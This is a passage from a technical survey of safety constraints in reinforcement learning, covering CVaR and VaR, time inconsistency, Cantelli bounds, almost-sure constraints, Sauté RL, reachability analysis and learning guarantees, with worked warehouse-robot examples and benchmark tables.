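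Suppose two robots fall independently, each with probability 0.008 per shift, and each fall has a cost of 100. At α = 0.01, each robot has a VaR of 0. But at least one of them falls in about 1.6% of shifts, so their combined VaR is 100. The pair can therefore fail a VaR limit that each robot passes separately. The CVaR is 80 for each robot and about 101 for the pair, well below the sum of 160.

Coherence depends on defining the tail carefully. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (another name for tail averages of this kind), point out that most definitions agree for continuous distributions but may differ when the distribution has jumps, and that some then lose coherence. For policy B at α = 0.1, the VaR is 0. The average over episodes that cost at least 0 is 1, and the average over those that cost more than 0 is 100. The CVaR is 10 because it includes only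 enough zero-cost episodes to fill the worst tenth. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk*, the abstract of a talk, calls this splitting the "atom" of probability at the VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev's first paper assumed continuous losses, and their 2002 sequel, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, established coherence for discrete losses too. The choice of definition matters in safe reinforcement learning because many benchmarks count unsafe steps, so episodes often have equal costs.

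### A plan that looks wrong halfway through

CVaR is harder to plan with than the mean. Suppose a robot minimises the CVaR of its total cost over a shift, at α = 0.1. In the first half, it meets a crowd with probability 0.1, which costs 50, and otherwise incurs no cost. In the second half, it can take a careful route that always costs 10, or a quick route that costs 40 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing.

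At the start of the shift, the best plan is to take the quick route if the robot meets a crowd. Shifts with a crowd cost at least 50 and all others cost at most 40, so the crowded shifts are the worst tenth. Their average cost is 54 with the quick route and 60 with the careful one. Once the robot has met a crowd, however, the CVaR of the remaining cost is 40 for the quick route and 10 for the careful one. A robot that recalculates at this point will switch to the careful route, and if it always does this, its CVaR for the whole shift is 60 instead of 54.

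This is called time inconsistency. Expected cost does not have this problem, because the expected cost of a whole shift is the average of the expected costs given each possible first half. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion* (2022) explains that CVaR does not combine over time in this way, so the recursion behind ordinary reinforcement learning fails.

One response is to change the measure by calculating the CVaR of the last step, then the CVaR of the step before it with that result included, and so on back to the start. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) calls this dynamic risk, as opposed to the static risk of the total cost, and notes that its optimal policies are time-consistent and need only the current state. But the recursion generally changes the objective, as *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) observes.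 In the example, the recursion gives the quick route after a crowd a score of 90, which is the average of the worst tenth of the worst tenth of shifts, so a limit on that score is no longer a limit on the average of the worst tenth.

The other response keeps the static CVaR and adds the running total of cost to the state. For a fixed z, the agent minimises E[max(C − z, 0)], which the added total makes an ordinary expected cost, charged at the end of the episode. An outer search then finds the best z. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) credits the method to Bäuerle and Ott in 2011, and *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses the same device for a broader class of static risk measures. In the example, where z is 50, a robot that has already incurred a cost of 50 is charged for every further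 unit and takes the route with the lower mean, while one that has incurred nothing cannot reach 50 by either route.

The solution is mathematically sound, but the behaviour it recommends is a little odd. After a bad morning, the robot ignores the tail of the afternoon's costs and considers only their average. People who work on the quick route might reasonably ask why the morning's crowd should affect the risk they face in the afternoon.

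Adding the running total also makes learning harder. Godbout and Durand note that the total can take any value in an unbounded range, which makes these methods inefficient in practice. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs* adds that the learning signal becomes sparse, so researchers often cap rewards or adjust the risk level gradually during training. Some problems don't need the extra variable. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* proves that if the agent only decides when to stop, and its payoff depends only on the time and state in which it stops, some optimal rule needs only the time and the current state.

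In 2015, Chow and others proposed tracking the current risk level, a number between 0 and 1, instead of the running total. In the example, a crowd would raise the level from 0.1 to 1, so the robot would rightly minimise the mean from then on. Many later methods built on this idea, but in 2023 Hau and others found problems where it returns a suboptimal policy. Godbout and Durand explain that the method fails because the value it calculates can be better than the policy's true CVaR. They also construct a problem in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every initial risk level, and they recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest.

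*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) uses the running total of cost to handle limits on the mean, the VaR and the tail in one framework. Its method penalises only the episodes that exceed a cost limit, whereas the Lagrangian method penalises cost in every episode. Its tail constraint limits the expected excess over a fixed k, E[max(C − k, 0)] ≤ b. This differs from a limit on CVaR, but setting z = k in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula shows that it guarantees a CVaR of at most k + b/α.

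### The worst tenth of episodes in simulation

Most published experiments report only the mean cost, even when the algorithm constrains the tail. Keswani and colleagues, for example, train with a CVaR limit, but their main benchmark table gives mean costs. In October 2026, Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail directly by running each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaging the ten highest costs to estimate the CVaR at α = 0.1. They called a policy "tail-safe" if this estimate was within the budget of 25.

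Tetteh and Fleming started with five standard algorithms that limit expected cost. Three combine the Lagrangian method with different training algorithms (SAC, TRPO and PPO). The other two, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and FOCOPS, solve a constrained problem at each policy update. In the three navigation tasks, a simple robot must reach a goal or press buttons among hazards. They did not have results for every algorithm on every task.

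| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
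| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | −0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

The worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Of the nine results, only CPO on PointGoal1 fits the paper's title, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. The other eight also exceed the budget on average, so they violate the ordinary constraint too. A later experiment on PointPush1, where the robot must push an object, gives a clearer example. One method had a mean cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204. The CVaR at α = 0.1 can be at most ten times the mean, apart from rounding, so practically all of the cost came from the worst tenth of episodes.

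Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stronger constraints, in 29 training runs on PointGoal1 and 9 on PointButton1.

- Feasibility gating (13 runs) learns to predict whether a violation lies ahead. In most versions it pursues reward only where the agent can apparently avoid one.
- Budget as state (4 runs) shows the agent how much of its budget is left and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget is gone.
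- The tail-driven Lagrangian (12 runs) adjusts the multiplier λ using the costs of the ten latest episodes, either through their CVaR or through their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. The worst tenth of ten episodes is a single episode, so the CVaR version is a noisy guide.
- The quantile critic (9 runs) predicts 32 quantiles of future cost for each state and action and penalises the average of the highest ones.

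All four failed in the same way. As the pressure to reduce cost increased, the return fell towards zero while the CVaR on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, the two families tested had returns near zero and CVaRs between 200 and 420. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may occupy places the robot needs to pass through, although they say their results do not isolate the cause. A conflict between safety and reward can't be the whole explanation. The hazards on PointGoal1 do not move, so a robot that started outside them and stood still would also earn almost no reward but would incur no cost, and training evidently failed to find even that policy.

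Tetteh and Fleming tested OQ-SAC, which penalises the average of the worst quarter of predicted costs and explores actions that look promising under optimistic estimates. It did much better on locomotion than on navigation. On four locomotion tasks, where a simulated body must run without exceeding a speed limit, it was tail-safe in every training run on three tasks and in four of five runs on the fourth, where the remaining run had a CVaR of 28.3. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, OQ-SAC had a return of 2,868 and a CVaR of 0, compared with 3,255 and 597 for SAC-Lagrangian. On the four navigation tasks in this experiment, neither OQ-SAC nor either of the two Lagrangian baselines was tail-safe, and no average return exceeded 8.

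The success in locomotion did not depend on constraining the tail. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised mean cost was also tail-safe in every run on both tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tried it. Some ordinary Lagrangian policies trained with a mean budget of 5 or 10 instead of 25 were tail-safe too, though with only one run each. These results are plausible because a low enough mean forces the CVaR down.

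Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the tail is controllable when the policy can often produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. In a sample of 200 episodes, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in every episode on HalfCheetah but in only 7% on PointButton1. The explanation fits their results, but some other difference between locomotion and navigation tasks could be responsible, because at least one method controlled the tail on every locomotion task and none did on any navigation task. They also varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, using one training run for each number.

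| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The first two rows show the difference between VaR and CVaR in real data. Both policies exceed the budget in at most 10% of episodes, so both pass a VaR limit of 25 at α = 0.1. The policy with two hazards exceeds the budget less often, but its CVaR of 116.2 is almost three times the other policy's. To produce that CVaR, its six unsafe episodes must have had an average cost of at least 177.

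### A limit built from the mean and the variance

CVaR and VaR both depend on rare episodes, which makes them hard to estimate, as a later section explains. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, replace them with a condition on the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the episode cost, to which every episode contributes. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance and any limit d above μ:

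P(C ≥ d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²).

No bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter. Requiring the right-hand side to be at most α and multiplying out gives (1 − α)σ² ≤ α(d − μ)², or

μ + σ√((1 − α)/α) ≤ d.

The mean must therefore be at least 3 standard deviations below the limit when α = 0.1, 7 when α = 0.02 and about 10 when α = 0.01.

The Cantelli limit also implies the CVaR limit. Let W be a weight equal to 1/α for episodes in the worst fraction α and 0 for the rest. W has mean 1 and variance 1/α − 1, and the CVaR is E[WC]. The CVaR therefore exceeds μ by the covariance of W and C, which is at most the product of their standard deviations, σ√((1 − α)/α). (If episodes are tied at the boundary, some weights lie between 0 and 1/α, and the variance is lower.) So every policy that passes the Cantelli limit passes the CVaR limit, and every policy that passes the CVaR limit passes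 the VaR limit. The warehouse policies illustrate the difference between the three limits when α = 0.01 and d = 25.

| Measure, α = 0.01 | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Within 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 20 | 0 | 5 | A, B and C |
| CVaR | 20 | 100 | 15 | A and C |
| Cantelli | 20 | 100 | 36.5 | A |

The Cantelli limit can be far too strict. Suppose a policy costs 20 in half of all shifts and nothing in the rest. Its cost never exceeds 25, but its mean and standard deviation are both 10, so its Cantelli score is about 109 and it fails. Policy A, which costs 20 in every shift, passes. The zero-cost shifts increase the variance and are therefore counted as risk, a problem García and Fernández warned of with variance criteria in general.

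Tangri and Calliess's algorithm, Canary, builds the limit into CPO. This requires writing the average of C² as a sum over steps, which is again possible using the running total. If yₜ is the total cost before step t, then C² = Σₜ (cₜ² + 2yₜcₜ).

Canary was tested on a running robot that must save energy, a navigation task and a small grid with icy tiles, with the total cost allowed to exceed its limit in at most 2% of episodes. It was compared with PPO without any constraint, a version of CPO that directly limits the probability of exceeding the cost limit, and two algorithms that limit CVaR (CPPO and CVaR-CPO). Each cell gives the average share of episodes over the limit during the second half of training, the share of the 30 training runs in which that average was at most 2%, and the return.

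| Algorithm | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 69.4%; 0%; 1,321 | 51.2%; 0%; 69.0 | 30.8%; 0%; 1.00 |
| CPO, probability | 3.0%; 0%; 203 | 6.0%; 0%; 12.1 | 4.1%; 7%; 0.96 |
| CPPO | 4.8%; 3%; 48 | 4.5%; 47%; 7.3 | 35.4%; 0%; 1.00 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8%; 0%; 123 | 1.5%; 87%; 6.4 | 2.0%; 53%; 0.93 |
| Canary | 0.2%; 100%; 81 | 1.1%; 87%; 4.0 | 1.6%; 87%; 0.67 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate on all three tasks, though CVaR-CPO matched its share of safe runs on PointGoal. Canary's return was usually somewhat lower. On EcoAnt, its return was two-fifths of CPO's. CPO's violation rate on that task was 3%, while Canary's was a tenth of what the constraint allowed.

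A policy that met a CVaR limit at α = 0.02 would exceed the cost limit in at most 2% of episodes, so the CVaR algorithms' higher rates mean that training did not produce policies that met the CVaR limit. Likewise, no Canary run on EcoAnt or PointGoal met the Cantelli limit on average over the second half of training, but most met the 2% limit because the Cantelli limit is much stricter. Some of Canary's advantage therefore comes from training with a much stricter limit than required, which a designer could also try with the other algorithms by setting a smaller α.

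Assuming a particular shape for the distribution would make the limit less strict. Yang and colleagues treat future cost as normally distributed, which puts the CVaR at α = 0.01 about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 10 under Cantelli's inequality. But Tangri and Calliess found that this assumption can badly understate the risk. In a typical Canary run on EcoAnt, the cost limit was 6.1 standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, the probability of exceeding it would be around one in a billion, while Cantelli's inequality allows up to 2.6%. The actual rate was about 0.2%, roughly two million times the normal estimate.

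## Requirements that allow no failure at all

Some designers want to rule out a failure completely, however rare it would be. They can state this requirement in two ways. An almost-sure constraint requires failure to have probability 0 under the modelled dynamics:

P(sₜ ∈ F for some t) = 0.

The corresponding limit on total cost C is P(C ≤ d) = 1. A worst-case constraint uses no probabilities. Instead, the designer specifies a set W of disturbances, such as every push of up to 50 newtons, and the policy must keep the agent out of F under every sequence of disturbances from W.

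Of the three warehouse policies, only policy A meets the almost-sure constraint on falls. Whether a policy meets an almost-sure limit on total cost depends only on its highest possible cost, which is 20 for policy A, 100 for policy B and 105 for policy C. Policy C falls a tenth as often as policy B but ranks last under this limit, because each of its falls comes with five bumps.

A policy can satisfy one of the two constraints and violate the other. If W omits a disturbance that the model allows, a policy may satisfy the worst-case constraint and still have a positive probability of failure. If W includes disturbances that never occur, the worst-case constraint is stricter. The constraints can differ even when W contains exactly the disturbances in the model. Suppose a disturbance is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the robot falls only if the disturbance is exactly 1. That value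 has probability 0, so the robot's policy satisfies the almost-sure constraint but violates the worst-case one.

This last kind of disagreement cannot arise in a problem with finitely many states and actions. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) notes that almost-sure and worst-case safety are equivalent in such problems. Any route into F has finitely many steps, each with positive probability, so the whole route has positive probability.

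Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove a related result for continuous systems. They assume that the safe region is closed and bounded, and that the disturbances can fall anywhere in a known bounded set. If the system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from some starting state, then the safe region must contain a smaller region that the system never leaves under any of these disturbances. So even a policy that is allowed a 99% probability of failure over an unlimited period needs a region where it has no risk of failure.

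### Why zero differs from a small tolerance

When δ = 0, a policy satisfies the constraint only if failure is impossible, whereas any positive δ allows failures that are rare enough. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) states that the set of almost-surely safe states depends only on which transitions have positive probability. Policy C would still violate the constraint if its falls were a million times rarer. To satisfy it, engineers would have to make falls impossible, for example by putting a gate across the stairs.

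*Bounds for Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes* (2022) notes that if every policy in a finite problem has a positive probability of failure, then those probabilities have a positive lower bound. A designer who keeps lowering the tolerance δ will therefore either find a policy with no risk or reach a value that no policy meets.

Allowing no failure also changes how an agent learns what is safe. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, consider an agent choosing among slot machines, each of which does damage with an unknown probability. If no damage is tolerated, the agent can reject a machine the first time it does damage, without ever rejecting a harmless one. A machine that does damage on 10% of pulls is rejected after 10 pulls on average.

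With a tolerance of 10%, a single instance of damage proves little, so the agent needs a statistical test. Suppose it must eventually reject every machine with a damage rate above 10%, and may wrongly reject a machine at or below 5% with probability at most 0.05. The paper's bound on the average number of pulls needed to reject an unsafe machine is then 146. With zero tolerance, a single instance of damage is enough to reject a machine, but testing alone can never confirm that the risk is zero. A machine with a one-in-a-million chance of damage per pull will take a million pulls on average to do any.

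*SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for requiring zero cost when the costs represent events such as car accidents. It says that a positive limit encodes an arbitrary notion of acceptable risk. Algorithms also need very different amounts of violation to learn different tasks, so the limit becomes a tuning parameter as well as a statement of what is safe. This is a fair criticism of some benchmark practice, such as the experiments described earlier that raised the limit from 0 to 0.1 because agents had learned nothing. The criticism is weaker when a designer derives the limit from the harm itself.

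### Making the remaining budget part of the state

An almost-sure limit on total cost requires a policy with memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a problem that has two actions. Going left earns 1 point, does 1 unit of damage and returns the agent to where it started. Going right ends the episode. If the agent may never exceed 5 units of damage, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so the agent must keep track of how many times it has gone left.

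A policy that does not depend on the past cannot do this. If it goes left with any positive probability q, it goes left six times in a row with probability q⁶, so the only such policy that meets the constraint always goes right and earns nothing. If the limit is instead 5 on average damage, such a policy can go left with probability 5/6 each time. It then also earns 5 on average, but it exceeds 5 units of damage in about a third of episodes.

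*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget z to the state to supply the missing memory. The method has four steps.

1. Set z₀ = d at the start of the episode.
2. After each step, update the budget: zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ.
3. Let the policy observe z along with the ordinary state.
4. Whenever z is below zero, replace the reward with minus infinity.

Because costs are non-negative, z stays below zero once it falls there. The total cost therefore stays within d exactly when z is at least zero at every step. This replaces the limit on total cost with a check at each step, and any standard algorithm can then train on the modified problem.

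Adding z also solves the earlier two-step problem, in which the agent may choose a costly action once but not twice. The agent reaches the second step with a budget of either 1 or 0, and it can choose the costly action only if the budget is 1.

Dividing by γ makes the unspent budget grow. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 25 becomes about 68 after 100 steps without cost, so the agent may do much more damage late in the episode. Sootla and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by setting γ = 1 for the safety cost.

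They prove that if the modified problem has an optimal policy with a finite score, that policy meets the limit with probability 1 and is also optimal for the constrained problem. But a computer cannot train on infinite penalties, so in practice the method uses a finite penalty n for each step with z below zero. This weakens the guarantee, because a policy that sometimes exceeds the limit can now score higher than one that never does. If exceeding the limit reduces the agent's score by 1,000 points in total, an action that earns 6 extra points still raises the expected score as long as its probability of causing the agent to exceed the limit is below 0.006.

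Raising n only partly solves the problem. When Sootla and colleagues trained a policy to balance a double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but the number was higher again at 10,000 and 100,000, which they attribute to numerical problems in training. When they removed z from the state, the policy left much of its budget unused and did the task considerably worse.

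They evaluated each policy on 100 episodes in most experiments. On the single-pendulum swing-up task, policies trained with Sauté RL stayed within budget in every episode, while the Lagrangian methods and CPO sometimes exceeded it. On two Safety Gym tasks, a few episodes exceeded the budget even with Sauté RL. These results are encouraging but do not show that the probability of exceeding the budget is zero, since a policy that fails in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance of completing 100 episodes without a failure. In Tetteh and Fleming's four runs, described in the previous section, including the remaining budget in the state did not control the worst episodes on navigation tasks.

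A policy that observes its budget can also work with budgets other than the one used in training. Sootla and colleagues trained a single policy for budgets from 5 to 100 by drawing a random budget from that range for each episode. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* builds on the same idea for language models and needs no Lagrange multiplier.

### Finding the states from which failure is avoidable

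Sauté RL penalises the agent after it has exceeded its safety budget, whereas reachability analysis identifies in advance the states from which failure can still be avoided. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the largest feasible set as the states from which some policy never violates the constraint. The states described earlier, from which failure can no longer be avoided, lie outside this set.

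Let h(s) be positive if s is in F and zero or negative otherwise. The value V(s) is the highest h that the agent will encounter from s onwards if it acts as safely as possible and the disturbances are as bad as possible. It satisfies

V(s) = max{ h(s), min over a of max over w of V(s′) },

where a is the agent's action, w is a disturbance from W, and s′ is the resulting state. The feasible set consists of the states with V(s) ≤ 0. Compared with the recursion for expected cost, a maximum over time replaces the sum, so good steps cannot offset a bad one, and a maximum over disturbances replaces the average.

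Suppose a robot drives along a corridor towards a stairwell at a speed of 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1, and then it moves at the new speed. It falls if it reaches the edge. In a second version, the wheels may slip whenever the robot moves, which carries it one cell further.

The computation starts by marking only the states at or beyond the edge as unsafe. Each pass then marks every state from which every action can lead to a marked state, and the computation stops when a pass marks no new states. The table gives the distance from the edge to the nearest unmarked state.

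| Speed | No slip, after one pass | No slip, final | Slip possible, after one pass | Slip possible, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

For example, a robot moving at speed 3, three cells from the edge, can brake to speed 2 and end the first step one cell from the edge. On the next step it moves at least one more cell and falls, so the second pass marks the starting state.

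The final distances do not depend on how often the wheels slip. A robot at speed 3 and a distance of 5 that brakes as hard as possible falls only if its wheels slip twice. The probability of this is 0.01 if they slip on one step in ten, and one in a million if they slip on one step in a thousand. Worst-case and almost-sure constraints exclude this state at both slip rates, while a tolerance of δ = 0.01 allows it at both.

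In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ganai, Gong and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no feasible set is too conservative to be practical in random environments, because even the best policy may have some probability of failure from much of the state space. They keep the maximum over time but average over the next states, which gives the probability of failure. In the corridor, their recursion would assign the excluded state a risk of 0.01 instead of only marking it unsafe.

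Once an algorithm knows the feasible set, it can look for reward within that set. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) notes that a policy stays in the set forever if it chooses only actions that keep it there, but that the paper's learned approximation does not guarantee this. Computing the set exactly is practical only for small problems. A grid with 100 values for each of six variables has a trillion cells.

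An algorithm that learns the set from samples can also settle on the useless answer that every state is unsafe. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, study a version of the recursion with deterministic dynamics in which every state is either safe or unsafe. Calling every state unsafe satisfies their equation, because each state then leads to an unsafe one. They found that training on some states known in advance to be safe helps prevent this.

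A more common remedy is discounting, which gives the recursion a single solution but can change which states count as safe. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a discounted version that mixes the current safety margin with the future value. Without disturbances, and with the sign of h used here, it is

V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{ h(s), min over a of V(s′) }.

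Suppose h is a robot's distance in metres past a wall, so h is negative in front of the wall. The robot is 1 metre in front of it and will inevitably be 0.1 metres past it on the next step and stay there. With γ = 0.9, the robot's current state has a value of 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.01. Because this value is negative, the calculation labels the state safe, even though the robot is certain to hit the wall on the next step. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different discounted recursion that keeps the original boundary between safe and unsafe states. This removes the error caused by discounting, though a neural network that learns the values may still introduce other errors.

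### Noise without a bound

Many models add normally distributed noise to the agent's motion at every step. This noise can be arbitrarily large, so every policy has a positive probability of failure. Suppose a robot stands 10 metres from the stairwell, and the noise moves it by a random distance with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. It would fall on the next step only if the noise moved it 1,000 standard deviations towards the stairs. The probability of this has about 217,000 zeros after the decimal point, but it is still positive. The robot therefore violates the almost-sure constraint, as does one that drives straight at the stairs.

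A safety definition that no policy can meet does not help a designer choose between policies. *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* (2024) notes that when noise is unbounded, every bounded region is unsafe under a definition that allows no failure, so it allows a small probability of failure over a fixed period.

Engineers can reply that the noise model is at fault. A motor has a maximum torque, and no gust of wind will carry a warehouse robot 10 metres in one step. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) points out that researchers often use normal distributions for quantities they know to be bounded. On this view, the tiny tail probabilities come from a convenient formula and are not evidence of real danger, so a designer may reasonably replace the distribution with a bounded set and require safety for every value in it.

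This is a good reply when the bound follows from physics. Otherwise, someone has to choose one, and a cautious choice can greatly restrict what the agent may do. If the chosen bound allows a slip to carry the corridor robot two extra cells instead of one, the shortest safe distance at speed 3 rises from 6 cells to 8. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) argues that known bounds are uncommon in practice and that assuming them makes controllers overly conservative.

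When the bound on disturbances is estimated from data, the safety guarantee becomes probabilistic. The 2017 framework computes a bounded set that contains the true disturbance at any single state with a chosen probability p. The robot may be safe against every disturbance in the set and still fail because the true one lies outside it. A designer who chooses p = 0.99 therefore accepts some risk, even though the constraint on the policy allows none.

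### Zero risk in the wrong model

Both strict constraints apply only to the model. If an engineer leaves slipping out of the corridor model, the analysis will correctly prove that a robot at speed 3 can stop safely from 4 cells away. But on a real floor where the wheels slip on one step in ten, the same robot will fall 19% of the time even with the best braking.

Because only the possible transitions matter, a learned model can get the probabilities badly wrong and still give the right answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano and colleagues show that it is enough for the model to identify which transitions have positive probability. They also calculate how many samples this takes. If every possible transition has a probability of at least μ, then for each state and action the agent needs

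(1/μ) × ln(2 × states² × actions / β)

samples to find them all with probability at least 1 − β, where β is the learning error. With 100 states, 4 actions, μ = 0.001 and β = 0.01, this is about 15,900 samples for each state and action, or 6.4 million in total.

The calculation depends on μ, which the agent cannot learn from the samples. Suppose that one transition leads to a fall with a probability of one in a million. An agent that takes 15,900 samples has a 98% chance of never seeing it. If it never does, the model will give the fall a probability of zero, and a policy that risks the fall will appear to have no risk. An error of one in a million would hardly affect an estimate of average cost, but here it causes an unsafe policy to be classified as safe.

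A requirement of zero failures is harder to meet when the data come from careful operation, because they may contain no failures. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), the agent must keep its total cost at exactly zero but learns only from records of safe behaviour. Since these records do not show which behaviour is unsafe, the method also uses a description of the safety constraint in ordinary language. The agent's knowledge of what to avoid then depends on what the person who wrote the description thought to include.

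## What a learning algorithm can guarantee under each definition

A definition of safety sets a requirement for a policy, but a learning algorithm has to find the policy from data, which may be unrepresentative. Safety theorems for learning algorithms therefore usually contain two probabilities. Typically, the algorithm is guaranteed, with probability at least 1 − β, to return a policy whose failure probability is at most ε. The learning error β bounds the chance that the collected data lead the algorithm to return a policy that fails more often than that. ε bounds the chance that the returned policy fails in a later episode, and the designer wants it to be no higher than the risk tolerance δ.

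### Two probabilities in one theorem

Suppose an engineer trains a policy once and runs it for one episode. With probability at most β the theorem does not hold for this policy, and the policy might then fail for certain. Otherwise it fails with probability at most ε. Hence

P(failure) ≤ β × 1 + (1 − β) × ε.

With β = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.05 + 0.00095, or about 0.051, and nearly all of it comes from the learning error. Reducing ε to zero, as an almost-sure constraint does, only lowers the bound to 0.05, while reducing β to 0.001 lowers it to about 0.002. The true risk may be far below 0.051, because the policy may miss its target only slightly when the guarantee fails, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

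The balance changes when the same policy runs many times, because β applies once per training run and ε applies in every episode. Over 1,000 independent episodes the bound is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.632, or about 0.65, and most of that comes from ε. A learning error also affects every copy of the policy, so if the data were misleading, all 100 robots in a fleet that shares the policy have the same fault. An operator who retrains the policy every week with fresh data takes the risk β again each time. If the training runs are independent and β = 0.05, the chance that the guarantee has failed for at least one policy can be as high as 64% after 20 weeks.

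Reducing β often takes fairly little extra data. In many theorems, the data required grows with ln(1/β), so reducing β from 0.05 to 0.001 takes about 2.3 times as much. An evaluator who reads "safe with 95% probability" should therefore ask which of the two probabilities the figure refers to.

### High confidence in an average

Such a theorem may limit expected cost rather than failures, as the one in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* does for each policy the agent runs. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a given episode costs k or more is then at most β + (1 − β)d/k. With β = 0.05 and the benchmark budget d = 25, the theorem allows a 29% chance that an episode costs 100 or more.

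The algorithm starts with a rough model of how the system moves and a known bound B on the size and roughness of that model's error. It draws many candidate models at random and requires each new policy to keep its expected cost within a slightly reduced budget in all of them. If at least one candidate is close enough to the real system, the policy stays within the full budget in that system. The theorem also assumes normally distributed noise and at least one policy that keeps its expected cost below the budget by some margin in every model that B allows.

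The difficulty is the number of candidates. For a system with four state variables and B = 3, the formula requires at least 200 million of them to be 95% sure that one is close enough, and more as the required closeness increases. The paper says the number can be large but finds that far fewer are enough in practice. On a simulated pendulum and a pole on a cart, the algorithm stayed within the cost limit throughout training, while a version that checked only the average model did not. A remote-controlled race car making 60 decisions a second also learned to drive faster to a goal behind a pile of tyres while keeping its cost within the limit. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions. The theorem does not strictly apply to the car, because its software used an ensemble of neural networks instead of the models in the theorem.

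A designer could turn this into a theorem about failures by assigning a cost of 1 to each unsafe step and setting d = 0.001. Boole's inequality then limits the failure probability to 0.001. But the candidates must be closer to the truth when the gap between the initial safe policy's expected cost and the budget is smaller. If that gap shrinks in proportion to the budget, which falls from 25 to 0.001, the candidates must be 25,000 times closer.

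### Safe after training or safe throughout

Some theorems cover only the final policy, and others cover every policy the agent runs during training. Only the second kind covers the risk to people who work near a robot while it learns.

Even a result about the whole of training can hide bad episodes. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common measure that adds up the expected cost minus the budget over all training episodes, so episodes below the budget can cancel out episodes above it. The warehouse robot trained with the Lagrangian method settled into driving fast in one round out of four. Its cost was 75 above the budget of 25 in the fast round and 25 below it in each of the three slow ones, so the differences add up to zero.

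Adding up only the positive differences fixes this, and researchers call the total hard constraint violation. By this measure the robot accumulates 75 every four rounds, or 18,750 in 1,000 rounds. The OptCMDP algorithm keeps the hard violation within a bound that grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. With 100 times as many episodes, the bound on the total grows about tenfold and the bound on the average per episode falls to about a tenth. The average therefore tends to zero, but the agent may still exceed the budget many times, especially early on.

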